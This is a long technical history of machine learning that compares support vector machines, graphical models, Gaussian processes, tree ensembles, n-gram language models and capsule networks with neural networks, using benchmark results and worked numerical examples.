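
The kernel matrix contains the similarity between every pair of training examples. For 60,000 images, it has 3.6 billion entries and takes up 14.4 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. For 1.2 million images, roughly the size of the ImageNet training set, it would take up about 5.8 terabytes.

Practical programs avoid storing the whole matrix. A method that John Platt of Microsoft published in 1998 computes the similarities as it needs them. It adjusts only two α values at a time, and a simple formula gives the best values for that pair. Bottou and Lin write in *Support Vector Machine Solvers* that programs that compute the full matrix in advance are not competitive.

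This solves the memory problem, but training is still slow. According to Bottou and Lin, training time grows between the square and the cube of the number of examples, depending on C. One reason is that every training example on the wrong side of the boundary becomes a support vector, so on noisy data the number of support vectors grows with the dataset. If the best possible boundary still misclassifies 5% of examples, a million training examples lead to about 100,000 support vectors. The machine then has to compare every new example with all of them. A neural network stays the same size however many examples it trains on, and one pass through the data takes time proportional to the number of examples.

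A support vector machine with a linear kernel, which uses the inputs as they are, takes much less computation to train. But then an engineer has to supply good features.

The kernel is also chosen before training and does not change, so it has the same weakness in a less visible form. *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* (Bengio and LeCun, 2007) describes a kernel machine as one large layer of template matchers followed by one layer of trainable weights. With a Gaussian kernel, each template is a whole training image, which the machine compares with a new image pixel by pixel. A photograph of a car may therefore be closer to one of a truck in the same place than to one of the same car further to the left. To handle ten horizontal positions, ten vertical ones, ten kinds of lighting and ten backgrounds, the machine could need 10,000 templates for one object. Theorems show that a Gaussian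 kernel machine can approximate any continuous function, but they do not limit the number of examples this takes.

LeCun's 2007 talk reported a test of this on stereo photographs of toys. With plain backgrounds, the support vector machine had an error rate of 11.6% and a convolutional network 5.8%. In a harder version with 291,600 training images, the toys' positions varied and the backgrounds were cluttered. The support vector machine's error rate rose to 43.3%, and the network's only to 7.8%. LeCun then removed the network's last layer and trained a support vector machine on the features the network had learned. This combination had an error rate of 5.9%, lower than either method alone, so the problem was the fixed features, not how the support vector machine drew its boundary.

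The convolutional network had an advantage in the test because it was designed for images. It applies the same weights at every position in the image, while a Gaussian kernel ignores how the pixels are arranged. Most computer-vision researchers of the time gave their support vector machines hand-designed image features, and a machine with those features would have been a stronger baseline.

### Graphical models

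Graphical models addressed a different complaint about neural networks. *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Daphne Koller of Stanford, one of the main developers of algorithms for learning graphical models, as saying that most real problems involve more than turning one list of inputs into one output. Mitchell gives an example with three variables: whether a person smokes, has lung cancer, and has an abnormal X-ray.

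The graph has an arrow from smoking to cancer and another from cancer to the X-ray. It states that the X-ray depends on smoking only through cancer. The joint probability of all three then factorises, meaning that it splits into a product of smaller pieces:

p(smoking, cancer, X-ray) = p(smoking) × p(cancer given smoking) × p(X-ray given cancer)

This saves little with three variables. But a full table for 30 yes-or-no variables has more than a billion entries, while a graph in which each variable depends directly on at most three others needs at most 240 numbers.

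Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of people smoke, and that 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers have cancer. The X-ray is abnormal for 90% of people with cancer and 10% of those without. Among smokers, 9% have cancer and an abnormal X-ray, and another 9% have an abnormal X-ray but no cancer, so a smoker with an abnormal X-ray has a 50% chance of having cancer. If nobody knows whether the patient smokes, the model combines both possibilities and gives a chance of about 21%. It can use the same numbers in reverse to work out how likely a cancer patient is to be a smoker.

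An ordinary neural network trained to predict cancer from the other two variables has no principled way to handle a missing input, and it cannot swap its inputs and outputs. A doctor also cannot read its weights or fill them in from published medical statistics.

Answering a question with a graphical model can be difficult because it means adding up the probabilities of every combination of the unobserved variables. If the graph is a chain, a program can sum over one variable at a time, and the work grows in proportion to the chain's length. In a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels, each linked to its neighbours, this method has to track about 100 pixels at once, which requires a table of about 10³⁰ entries. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that the general problem is NP-hard, so researchers don't expect to find an efficient exact method that works for all graphs.

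Researchers turned to approximations, which either draw random samples from the model or replace the true distribution with a simpler one that is as close to it as possible. Both approaches made larger models usable, but sampling could take a very long time, and it was often hard to tell how far off an answer was.

Someone also had to choose the variables. This is easy for a medical diagnosis but hard for a photograph, where the useful intermediate quantities have no names. Bengio and LeCun wrote that hand-designed graphical models, like hand-designed kernels, allowed quick progress on one task but required new human work for the next. LeCun told Mitchell that even the trainable ones remained shallow. He was a rival, and he overlooked some mixed cases, such as the deep belief network, a graphical model with several learned layers that Geoffrey Hinton's group used to help revive neural networks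 in 2006.

Graphical models kept their advantage on problems where people know the structure and care about uncertainty. For example, Microsoft's TrueSkill, which has matched players on Xbox Live since the mid-2000s, treats each player's skill as a hidden variable. After every game, it updates its estimate of that skill and the uncertainty in that estimate.

### Gaussian processes and MacKay's question

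A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The user chooses a kernel, which sets how strongly the function's values at any two points should be correlated. Given some known values, the process predicts the value at a new point as a weighted sum of similarities, much as a support vector machine does. It also gives a margin of error, which grows with distance from the data. The standard calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of examples.

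In the mid-1990s, Radford Neal of the University of Toronto found that Gaussian processes are closely related to neural networks. He considered a network with one hidden layer and random weights, scaled so that its output stays finite as hidden units are added. The output is a sum of small independent contributions from the units, so by the central limit theorem its distribution approaches a Gaussian as their number grows. In the limit of infinitely many units, the random network is a Gaussian process, and its predictions can be computed from a formula without gradient descent.

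This seemed to make the network unnecessary, but David MacKay of Cambridge, who did much to popularise Gaussian processes, asked in 1997 whether the field had thrown out the baby with the bathwater. Researchers had valued neural networks because they were supposed to discover features, whereas a Gaussian process only smooths between known points. MacKay suspected that people had both oversold networks and underestimated smoothing. In Neal's limit, no single hidden unit matters and the features amount to a fixed kernel. The infinite network therefore cannot learn features, which is partly why it is easier to analyse.

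Gaussian processes are still useful when each data point is hard to obtain. DeepMind used them to choose settings for AlphaGo before its match with Lee Sedol, and the new settings raised the program's win rate against its earlier version from 50% to 66.5%.

### Nearly level on digits

MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. LeCun and three co-workers used it for a broad comparison in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998), and LeCun and Cortes kept a list of later results in *The MNIST Database of handwritten digits*.

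| Year | Method | Altered copies added to training images | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Support vector machine | No | 1.4% |
| 1998 | LeNet-5, a convolutional network | No | 0.95% |
| 1998 | Support vector machine | Yes | 0.8% |
| 1998 | LeNet-5 | Yes | 0.8% |
| 1998 | Three smaller convolutional networks combined | Yes | 0.7% |
| 2002 | Support vector machine | Yes | 0.56% |
| 2003 | Convolutional network | Yes | 0.4% |
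| 2010 | Six-layer network without convolutions | Yes | 0.35% |

LeCun put the uncertainty of the 1998 figures at about 0.1 percentage points, or ten test images, so the best results of that year were too close to rank. He found the support vector machine's accuracy "most remarkable" because the standard version was designed without any knowledge of images and would have done just as well if the pixels in every picture had been scrambled in the same way.

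The methods differed more in computation than in error rate. A standard support vector machine needed about 14 million multiplications and additions to recognise one digit, compared with roughly 400,000 for LeNet-5. A compressed version of the support vector machine needed 650,000 and had an error rate of 1.1%. LeCun expected neural networks' advantage in speed and memory to become more striking as datasets grew.

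In 2002, MNIST results alone gave no strong reason to prefer neural networks. The digits are small, centred and on a plain background, so learned features can add little.

### Speech and photographs

The established method in speech recognition was a graphical model called the hidden Markov model. It treats speech as a chain of hidden states, each roughly a part of a speech sound, and each state produces a short slice of audio. Because the graph is a chain, exact inference is fast. A separate component, a mixture of Gaussian distributions, estimated how well each slice of audio fitted each state.

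From 2009, researchers replaced the Gaussian mixtures with deep neural networks and kept the chain. That year Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Hinton reported an error rate of 23.0% in recognising individual speech sounds on TIMIT, a small standard test. The best earlier system they compared it with had an error rate of 24.4%. The larger gains came with more data. In 2012 Hinton and ten co-workers at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM pooled their results. On recorded telephone conversations, with the same 309 hours of training speech, the word error rate was 27.4% with Gaussian mixtures and 18.5% with a deep network. Gaussian mixtures needed about 2,000 hours to reach 18.6%. On 50 hours of broadcast news, the word error rate was 18.8% with Gaussian mixtures and 17.5% with a deep network, a much smaller difference.

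These comparisons are more informative than most because both systems trained on the same recordings, and large companies with mature speech products had a strong incentive to make the older method work well. In them, neural networks outperformed one part of a probabilistic model, but the rest of that model stayed in use for several more years.

The gap on ImageNet was larger. The contest counted an answer as right if the correct label was among a program's five guesses. AlexNet's error rate in 2012 was 15.3%, and the runner-up's was 26.2%. The earlier winners had trained linear support vector machines on features that engineers had designed, because ordinary kernels required too much computation for more than a million images.

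AlexNet's winning error rate came from averaging seven networks, two of which had first trained on additional ImageNet pictures. Averaging five networks without the extra pictures gave an error rate of 16.4%, and a single network had about 18%. The extra data and the averaging account for roughly three of the eleven points, and the rest is far more than support vector machines had gained in the two previous years. Understanding AI quotes the contest's organiser, Fei-Fei Li, as recalling that most people had seen the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass".

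LeCun told Mitchell that, shortly before this, reviewers at the main computer-vision conference had rejected one of his papers, partly because they had never heard of the method and did not believe it could work so well. By his account, the conference went from rejecting every paper that used neural networks in 2012 to accepting only papers that used them by 2014.

### Hinton's diagnosis

The usual explanation in the late 1990s was that backpropagation could not make good use of several hidden layers. Hinton later argued that this was largely wrong. He blamed computers that were thousands of times too slow, labelled datasets that were hundreds of times too small, and initial weights in deep networks that were too small, so the gradients shrank toward zero as they passed back through the layers.

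Before ImageNet, Fei-Fei Li had helped build a standard set of about 9,000 photographs for image recognition. The ImageNet contest used about 1.4 million, roughly 150 times as many. Her team calculated that labelling the full collection with student helpers would take more than 18 years. They instead paid people over the internet and finished in two years. Many colleagues doubted that the algorithms of the day would benefit from so many images.

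The last row of the digit table is even closer to a direct test. Dan Cireşan and co-workers in Switzerland trained that network, which had no convolutions, with ordinary backpropagation on many distorted images. The main change was the use of a graphics chip. The method, which dates from the 1980s, had a lower error rate than any support vector machine on LeCun and Cortes's list.

More data could in principle have helped support vector machines too, but their training time grew at least with the square of the number of examples, and a fixed kernel could not learn better features from more images.

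Hinton's account is too generous to the field in one respect, because anyone interested in recognising objects could have seen the neural network's advantage over the support vector machine at least five years before AlexNet. In LeCun's tests on toys, which used fewer than 300,000 images and computers of the mid-2000s, the network's error rate was already less than a fifth of the support vector machine's.

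### The exception: tables of data

Hinton also distinguished images and speech, which have a great deal of structure that no simple model can capture, from datasets with fewer variables, more noise and simpler structure. He thought a support vector machine or a Gaussian process was a sensible choice for the second kind. Much of the data in business and medicine is of this kind: tables with a row for each customer or patient and columns for age, income or blood pressure. *Recipe for Fast Large-scale SVM Training* (Glasmachers, 2022) still described support vector machines as a standard tool, particularly for tables.

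The strongest methods for tables, however, were ensembles of decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income is above 40,000, and each result leads to another test or to a prediction. In the late 1970s, Ross Quinlan wrote an influential program that learned such trees to predict the outcome of a simple chess endgame. Mitchell thinks decision trees were probably among the most widely used machine-learning methods in business by 2010.

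A single tree is often inaccurate, so boosting adds many small ones in sequence, each trained on the errors that remain. If a house sold for 300,000 and the first tree predicts 250,000, the second tree is trained to predict the missing 50,000. If it predicts 40,000, the third is trained on the remaining 10,000.

In 2022 Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux compared tree ensembles with neural networks on 45 tables, most of them with about 10,000 training rows. They searched extensively for good settings for every method, so the test came close to a controlled comparison. The tree ensembles performed better and needed less computing time. The experiments suggested that this was partly because networks tended to learn functions that were too smooth, while real tables often contain sharp jumps, such as a rule that applies from a certain age. Columns with no useful information also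 hurt standard networks more than they hurt trees.

Tabular data was an exception to the dominance of neural networks, but the exception has since become much smaller. TabPFN, from Frank Hutter's group in Freiburg, is a transformer trained on millions of artificial tables. It takes a whole new table as input, with both labelled and unlabelled rows, and predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. In January 2025 the group reported in *Nature* that, on tables of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of the strongest older methods that had been tuned for four hours.

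Its successors work on larger tables. In its developers' tests, TabPFN-2.5, released in November 2025, beat the boosted-tree program XGBoost on every classification table of up to 10,000 rows and on 87% of the larger ones, up to 100,000 rows, with both programs at their default settings. In February 2026 a group that included Varoquaux released TabICLv2, which did better than TabPFN-2.5 on standard benchmarks without any tuning.

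Like a support vector machine, TabPFN classifies a new row by comparing it with stored ones, but it learned how to compare them. It also has a version of the support vector machine's scaling problem, because the computation needed to compare all rows with one another grows with the square of their number. Boosted trees can train on millions of rows with an ordinary processor, and they are still the usual choice for very large tables.

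## Attempts to improve on word-counting language models

In language modelling, neural networks had to displace the n-gram model, which counts short word sequences and is simpler than a support vector machine. Speech recognition relied on it for about thirty years from 1980, and machine translation later did too. A speech recogniser needs a language model because many phrases sound alike. It multiplies the probability of the audio given each candidate sentence by the language model's probability for that sentence, and picks the candidate with the highest product.

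### Counting three words

A trigram model predicts each word from the two before it. The table below adapts an example from Goodman's *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* (2001), with mostly invented counts. In this example, "party on" occurs 20 times in the training text.

| Word after "party on" | Count | Plain estimate | Kneser-Ney estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | 8 | 0.40 | 0.369 |
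| Saturday | 6 | 0.30 | 0.269 |
| Wednesday | 5 | 0.25 | 0.219 |
| Stan | 1 | 0.05 | 0.013 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 0 | 0.006 |
| Francisco | 0 | 0 | 0.000015 |

The plain estimate is the count divided by 20. It gives "Tuesday" a probability of zero, so a recogniser could never output "party on Tuesday", however clear the audio. It also gives "Stan" too high a probability, since that word probably turned up once by chance. Missing trigrams like "party on Tuesday" are common. *Two Decades of Statistical Language Modeling* (Rosenfeld, 2000) reports that a third of the trigrams in new newspaper articles had never occurred in 38 million words of text from the same source.

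Smoothing moves some probability from sequences that occurred to sequences that did not. The most successful version, by Reinhard Kneser and Hermann Ney, subtracts a fixed discount from every count, which is 0.75 in this example. Four different words followed "party on", so the discount frees 3 of the 20 counts, or 15% of the probability. Kneser-Ney smoothing divides the freed probability among words according to how many different words each has followed, not how often it occurred. "Francisco" is a common word, but it nearly always follows "San", so it gets almost none. The table uses assumed shares of the freed probability, 4% for each day of the week and 0.01% for "Francisco". The probability of "Friday" after "party on" is then (8 − 0.75)/20 + 0.15 × 0.04, or about 0.369.

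Good smoothing also makes longer sequences useful. *Skip-gram Language Modeling Using Sparse Non-negative Matrix Probability Estimation* (2014) compared sequences of five and eight words, using a training text of about 0.8 billion words. The longer sequences lowered perplexity from 67.6 to 62.9 with Kneser-Ney smoothing, but raised it from 79.9 to 83.5 with Katz smoothing, an older method. Even with Kneser-Ney, Goodman found no improvement beyond seven words.

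### What the rivals added

Researchers knew that language does not work by threes, and from the mid-1980s they tried to add what the trigram left out.

**Word classes** group similar words. A class model first predicts that a day of the week follows "party on", then predicts which day, so it can use the counts for "Wednesday" and "Friday" to predict "Tuesday". Classes found by programs usually worked better than grammatical categories such as noun and verb. But Rosenfeld pointed out that the programs could not reliably classify rare words, which had the most to gain from being grouped.

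**Cache models** raise the probability of words that have already occurred in the same document. Topic models do this for related words too. One version, latent semantic analysis, compresses a table of how often each word occurs in each document into 100 to 150 dimensions. After a document mentions loans, the model gives other financial words a higher probability.

**Maximum-entropy models** combine many kinds of evidence in one formula:

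P(w given h) = exp(Σ λₖ fₖ(w, h)) / Z(h)

Here w is the next word and h is the text before it. Each feature fₖ is usually 1 or 0. For example, a feature might be 1 when w is "teacher" and "school" occurred earlier. *A maximum entropy approach to adaptive statistical language modelling* (Rosenfeld, 1996) used such "trigger pairs" to bring in information from further back in a document. Training sets the weights λₖ so that each feature's expected frequency under the model matches its frequency in the training text, and Z(h) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula is a softmax over weighted sums of features, so a maximum-entropy model is equivalent to the last layer of a neural network whose features a person has chosen.

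**Structured models** use grammar to predict words. *Exploiting Syntactic Structure for Language Modeling* (Chelba and Jelinek, 1998) described a model that parses a sentence from left to right while predicting it. In "the letters that the lawyer sent yesterday were lost", a trigram model predicts "were" from only "sent yesterday". A structured model can identify "letters" as the main noun of the whole phrase and predict a plural verb.

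Rosenfeld and Goodman collected the gains that researchers had reported over a trigram model:

| Model | Reduction in perplexity | Reduction in word errors |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic word classes | about 10% | not given |
| Decision trees asking about the last 20 words | 4% | not given |
| Maximum entropy with trigger pairs | up to 39% | up to 14% |
| Latent semantic analysis | 30% | 16% |
| Chelba and Jelinek's structured model | 11% | 1%, on telephone conversations |
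| Eugene Charniak's later structured model | 24% | not given |

These figures are not directly comparable because the researchers used different texts and baselines. The decision trees took many months to train, and IBM's researchers largely abandoned them after a second attempt.

### Why better linguistics gained so little

Several of the gains overlapped. Goodman noted that trigger pairs lowered perplexity by about 25% on their own, but by perhaps 7% to 15% when the model already had a cache. The most useful trigger for a word was usually the word itself, and a cache already captures that repetition.

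Goodman suspected the same of grammar and tested it with Chelba. Adding the structured model to a trigram with a cache lowered perplexity from 143.4 to 130.7, or 8.8%. Adding it to a model with word classes lowered perplexity from 144.7 to 137.0, or 5.3%. Goodman assumed that caches and grammar capture unrelated information, so he took the smaller gain as a sign that the word classes already captured roughly 40% of what the grammar contributed. This is plausible, since a parser also sorts words into categories, but the method is rough, and he acknowledged that the whole evaluation might be flawed. He wrote that he and Chelba drew opposite conclusions from it, one pessimistic and the other optimistic.

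Grammatical knowledge also improves the prediction of each word only slightly. Suppose a model could tell whether a sentence was grammatical, and this gave it one bit of information, enough to halve the number of equally likely possibilities. Goodman pointed out that in a 20-word sentence this is only 0.05 bits per word, which lowers perplexity by about 3%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a grammar broad enough to accept nearly all real sentences also accepts many ungrammatical ones.

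The trigram's crudeness was also an advantage because the model needed only raw text, and a program could count hundreds of millions of words quickly. A parser had to learn from sentences that people had analysed by hand, and there were far fewer of these. More detailed models also tended to divide the data into smaller portions, leaving less evidence for each estimate.

The trigram still left out much that could help predict text. Rosenfeld described experiments in which people easily and substantially improved on a language model's predictions, apparently by using grammar, common sense and knowledge of the subject. He thought n-grams had "succeeded too well" and so held back work on models with more knowledge of language. Researchers lacked a way to build such knowledge into a model that could also learn from a lot of text.

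### Goodman's combination and his verdict

Goodman also tested the techniques in combination. His full model combined Kneser-Ney smoothing, five-word sequences, word classes and caches. It also had separate models for different types of sentence, and "skipping" models that ignore one of the previous words. If the training text contains "show Stan a good time", a skipping model can use it to predict the last word of "show John a good time".

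Compared with a Katz-smoothed trigram, the combination halved perplexity with 100,000 words of training text. With 284 million words, it cut perplexity by 41%, or 38% without punctuation. In speech recognition, a version without the cache made 8.9% fewer word errors. This gain was smaller partly because the model could only choose among the recogniser's 100 best guesses for each sentence. Even perfect choices would have lowered the error rate only from 10.1% to 5.2%.

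The cache, which contributed most of the perplexity gain on the smaller training texts, did not reduce speech recognition errors. A recogniser's cache includes the words it got wrong, so one error makes the same error more likely later.

A complete version of the combined model would have been very roughly 32 times the size of a trigram. Goodman avoided building it by storing only the counts he needed for his test texts, which a working product cannot do. In a section he called a "long rambling cynical diatribe", he concluded that practical reductions in word errors were hopeless. Researchers could beat the trigram, but no improvement was worth the extra memory and time it required. He also accused the field of creating an illusion of progress by comparing new models with a plain trigram instead of a well-smoothed five-word model or one with a cache.

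He thought perplexity also made small improvements look larger than they were. A drop in perplexity from 100 to 90 is 10%, but in bits per word it is a drop from 6.64 to 6.49, or about 2%. He suspected that speech recognition errors tracked bits per word more closely than perplexity, but admitted that his evidence for this was weak.

Google's researchers improved n-grams more simply, by counting far more text. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, trained on up to 2 trillion words and stored up to 300 billion sequences. Their method, which they named Stupid Backoff, is much simpler than standard smoothing. According to their 2008 patent application, if a sequence is missing from the table, the program drops its first word, looks up the shorter sequence and multiplies its relative frequency by a constant penalty. The resulting scores do not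 add up to 1, so they are not true probabilities. Yet as the training text grew, the quality approached that of Kneser-Ney smoothing. Careful statistics mattered less with enough data, as did the linguistics that earlier models had tried to add.

### The first neural language models

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues presented their neural language model in 2000 and published the full version in 2003. It looks up a vector for each of the previous few words, joins the vectors, and passes the result through a hidden layer and a softmax over the whole vocabulary. Backpropagation trains the word vectors along with the other weights.

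The 2000 version had a perplexity about 25% lower than a trigram's. Goodman obtained the same data and tested whether the trigram was a strong enough baseline. Its perplexity was 348, and Kneser-Ney smoothing alone lowered that to 316. A model with word classes reached 271, and the strongest counting model Goodman built from the same preceding words reached 254.6, slightly below the best neural result of 258. But the network had been mixed with the weak trigram, and Goodman expected it to improve noticeably with a better one. He called its results "really very good", especially for such a simple network.

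The 2003 model was slow to train because its softmax needs a score for every word in the vocabulary at every training step, whereas an n-gram model only adds 1 to a count. On 14 million words of news, it had a perplexity about 8% lower than the best n-gram model, after about three weeks of training on 40 processors. Researchers were already training n-gram models on hundreds of millions of words.

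For several years, researchers therefore used neural models mainly to re-rank the top outputs of an n-gram system. Schwenk and Koehn (2008) used this method in *Large and Diverse Language Models for Statistical Machine Translation* to improve on a strong baseline by more than 2 points on BLEU, a standard 100-point measure of translation quality.

In 2010 Tomáš Mikolov and four co-workers used a recurrent network, which has no fixed limit on how many earlier words can affect its prediction. A mixture of several such networks had about half the perplexity of a standard n-gram model. When the models were trained on the same amount of data, word errors on *Wall Street Journal* speech fell by around 18%, twice the reduction Goodman had achieved by combining every counting technique he could. On a harder task the reduction was about 5%, although the n-gram model was trained on much more text. Goodman's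 pessimism was justified for the techniques he had combined, but not for language modelling in general.

### Why vectors share what counts cannot

An n-gram model treats words as unrelated symbols. In Rosenfeld's example, "bank" is no closer to "loan" than to "Brazil".

In a neural model, the score of a possible next word is the dot product of its vector with a vector the network computes from the context. Suppose, with only two numbers per word, that "Wednesday" is (0.9, 0.1), "Tuesday" is (0.8, 0.2) and "Brazil" is (0.1, 0.9). When "Wednesday" follows "party on" in the training text, gradient descent moves the context vector towards the vector for "Wednesday". If it adds the whole of (0.9, 0.1), the scores change as follows:

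- "Wednesday" rises by 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.
- "Tuesday" rises by 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.
- "Brazil" rises by 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

The real update also subtracts an average of all the word vectors, which lowers the scores of unrelated words. The network therefore learns almost as much about "Tuesday" as about "Wednesday" from one example. What it learns also carries over between similar contexts, for example to "meeting on" if "party" and "meeting" have similar vectors.

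Word classes also share information between words, but each word usually belongs to a single class, and words can be alike in one respect and different in another. Goodman gives the example of "a" and "an", which follow the same words but precede different ones. He had to use one set of classes for predicting a word and another for predicting the word after it. Two word vectors can be close in some of their numbers and far apart in others, and training determines which similarities help prediction.

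### The One Billion Word results

Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues introduced a large common test for language models in *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (2013). It has about 0.8 billion words of training text and a fixed vocabulary of 793,471 words, so the perplexities of different models can be compared. Chelba, who had earlier worked on structured models, was by then at Google. Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, also at Google, then trained much larger neural networks on the benchmark in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016).

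| Year | Model | Parameters (billions) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Maximum entropy, four-word sequences | 6 | 101.3 |
| 2013 | Stupid Backoff, five-word sequences | 1.13 | 87.9 |
| 2013 | Kneser-Ney, five-word sequences | 1.76 | 67.6 |
| 2013 | Recurrent network with maximum-entropy features | 20 | 51.3 |
| 2015 | Recurrent network alone | 4.1 | 68.3 |
| 2015 | Counting model with skipping | 33 | 52.9 |
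| 2016 | Small LSTM | 0.82 | 54.1 |
| 2016 | Best single LSTM | 1.04 | 30.0 |
| 2016 | Ten LSTMs mixed with the 2015 counting model | not given | 23.7 |

As late as 2015, one could still doubt that neural networks were better than counting models. A recurrent network alone did no better than Kneser-Ney smoothing, a twenty-year-old method, and a new counting model nearly matched the best network that also used word-sequence features. The large LSTMs removed this doubt, because adding a Kneser-Ney model to ten of them lowered perplexity by only about one point, whereas earlier networks had depended on such additions.

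The models were trained on the same data, but the LSTMs used far more computation. The Kneser-Ney model took 3 hours to train on 100 ordinary processors, while the best LSTMs took three weeks on 32 graphics chips. Extra computation would have done little for the counting model, since using sequences of eight words instead of five lowered its perplexity by less than 5 points. More text would have helped it, and Jozefowicz and colleagues acknowledged that a billion words was only a medium-sized dataset for counting, though very large for a neural network.

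A longer memory explains only part of the LSTM's lead. The benchmark's sentences are in random order, so no model could gain from earlier sentences. *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation* (2017) limited an LSTM to a fixed number of preceding words, like an n-gram model. The LSTM kept improving as the sequences grew, and nearly matched the unrestricted one with sequences of about 13 words. Counting is useless at that length because almost every sequence is new.

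The LSTM's lead over Kneser-Ney smoothing was also largest on rare words, as one would expect if sharing information was its main advantage. The best single model computed its input vectors from spelling, so it gave the misspelling "incerdible", which was not in its vocabulary, a vector close to that of "incredible".

### The linguists' objection

Many linguists thought this line of work had the wrong goal. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Noam Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order. He argued that because neither had presumably ever occurred in English, any statistical model would treat them as equally remote from the language, although every speaker knows that only the first is grammatical. He also argued that English sentences can nest one "if … then" inside another without limit, and that no model with a fixed number of states, including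 any n-gram model, can handle this.

The broader objection is that a sentence's probability depends on many things besides grammar. "The sky is green" breaks no rule of English, but it is improbable because the sky is not usually green. On this view, a program that predicted text perfectly would still not explain which sentences are possible in a language, or how children learn this from so few examples.

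Engineers replied that they had a different job. A speech recogniser has to choose between "recognise speech" and "wreck a nice beach", which are both grammatical, so it has to estimate which is more likely. Rosenfeld thought linguistic theory had helped surprisingly little because it tries to separate what is in the language from what is not. But he wanted to build linguists' knowledge into statistical models as a starting assumption that data could override, and he quoted Jelinek's call to "put language back into language modeling".

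Chomsky's argument about nesting is sound for n-grams, but his claim about the two sentences was too strong. It holds for plain counts, which give both sentences a probability of zero. In 2000 Fernando Pereira trained a simple word-class model on newspaper text, and it gave the grammatical sentence a probability about 200,000 times higher than the reversed one.

Neural models later did better. In 2018 Kristina Gulordava and co-workers tested LSTMs on grammatical but meaningless sentences in four languages, so meaning could not help them. The networks usually preferred the correct singular or plural form, even when other words separated it from the word it had to agree with, and in Italian they did nearly as well as people. They had learned this by predicting the next word, without being given grammatical rules. The objection that prediction does not explain language still stands, because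 a network's ability to follow a rule does not explain why the language has it.

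## Designs drawn from the brain and from human learning

The large LSTMs of 2016 learned from about 0.8 billion words, many times more than a child hears before learning to talk. Similarly, MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) suggested that a network might need 40 million pictures of hot dogs to recognize one, whereas a two-year-old needs to see only one. The 40 million figure is an exaggeration, since AlexNet trained on about 1,200 pictures per category, but that is still far more than a child needs. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum point out in *The Omniglot challenge* (2019) that programs learning an Atari video game typically got 900 hours of practice, while people can learn one in minutes.

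Several groups took their designs from the brain or from human learning, hoping for programs that would need less data or energy, or cope better with unfamiliar situations. Many of these designs did well on small tests, but few did on large ones.

### Capsule networks

Geoffrey Hinton, whose own work had helped make neural networks dominant, complained to MIT Technology Review that researchers at most conferences presented "minor variations" instead of asking what existing methods did badly. His answer was that convolutional networks have trouble with new viewpoints. Because they use the same weights everywhere in an image, they can recognise an object wherever it appears. But they have to learn separately what it looks like when tilted, stretched or enlarged, and the number of combinations of these changes grows exponentially.

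An ordinary unit outputs one number, which can represent how strongly a feature is present but not its slant. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) replaced single units with small groups called capsules, each of which outputs a vector. The vector's length, between 0 and 1, is the probability that a particular object or part is present. Its direction represents properties such as size and slant.

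Capsules for parts then have to find the whole they belong to, through a procedure called routing by agreement:

1. Each part multiplies its vector by a learned matrix for each possible whole. The result is a prediction of that whole's vector.
2. Each part divides its output among the wholes, equally at first.
3. Each whole adds up the predictions it receives, weighted by those shares. It then shrinks the total from length L to L²/(1 + L²), which is always below 1.
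4. Each part takes the dot product of its prediction and the whole's vector. It adds this to a running score for that whole, and a softmax turns the scores into new shares.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, usually for three rounds in all.

For example, an image might contain a rectangle and a triangle, which could form a house or a sailing boat. Both parts predict the vector (2, 0) for the house. For the boat, the rectangle predicts (0, 2) and the triangle predicts (0, −2), because they are in the wrong positions for a boat. Each part first splits its output equally between the house and the boat. The house's total is then (2, 0), which shrinks to (0.8, 0), while the boat's predictions cancel out. The dot product of each part's prediction with the house's vector is 1.6, so the house's share of each part's output rises from 50% to 83%, and then to 97% in the third round. In that round, the house's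 vector has a length of 0.94, and the boat's is still 0.

The network recomputes these shares for every image, but backpropagation still trains the matrices, so capsules were a new architecture within the existing paradigm.

On digits, they clearly beat the convolutional networks that Sabour and colleagues trained for comparison:

| Test | Capsule network error | Convolutional network error |
|---|---|---|
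| MNIST | 0.25% | 0.39% |
| Two digits on top of each other | 5.2% | 8.1% |
| Digits distorted in ways absent from training | 21% | 34% |

On MNIST the capsule network also had less than a quarter as many weights. But on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, seven capsule networks combined had an error rate of 10.6%. Sabour and colleagues noted that this was about what convolutional networks had achieved when first applied to CIFAR-10. By 2017 the best convolutional networks had error rates below 3%. Sabour and colleagues attributed their result partly to the capsule network's tendency to account for everything in an image, because the backgrounds of photographs vary too much for a network of reasonable size.

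Sabour and colleagues likened capsules to recurrent networks for speech in the early 2000s, as a better idea that still needed many small insights. Researchers had not found those insights by 2023, when Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues reported in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* that the best capsule design had reached only 60% accuracy on ImageNet. That was roughly the level of a single AlexNet in 2012, while the best transformers and convolutional networks had reached about 90%.

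They also trained 121 versions of the network to find out why. In a typical one with 16 capsules in each of its early layers, only about seven in the third layer and six in the fourth ever became active, because the gradients reaching the others had vanished. Most capsules in the middle layers sent their output to the same one or two places whatever the image. The design was meant to assemble parts into wholes, and the networks were not doing this. Capsules also ran poorly on existing chips and software, as *An Algorithm for Routing Capsules in All Domains* (2019) notes.

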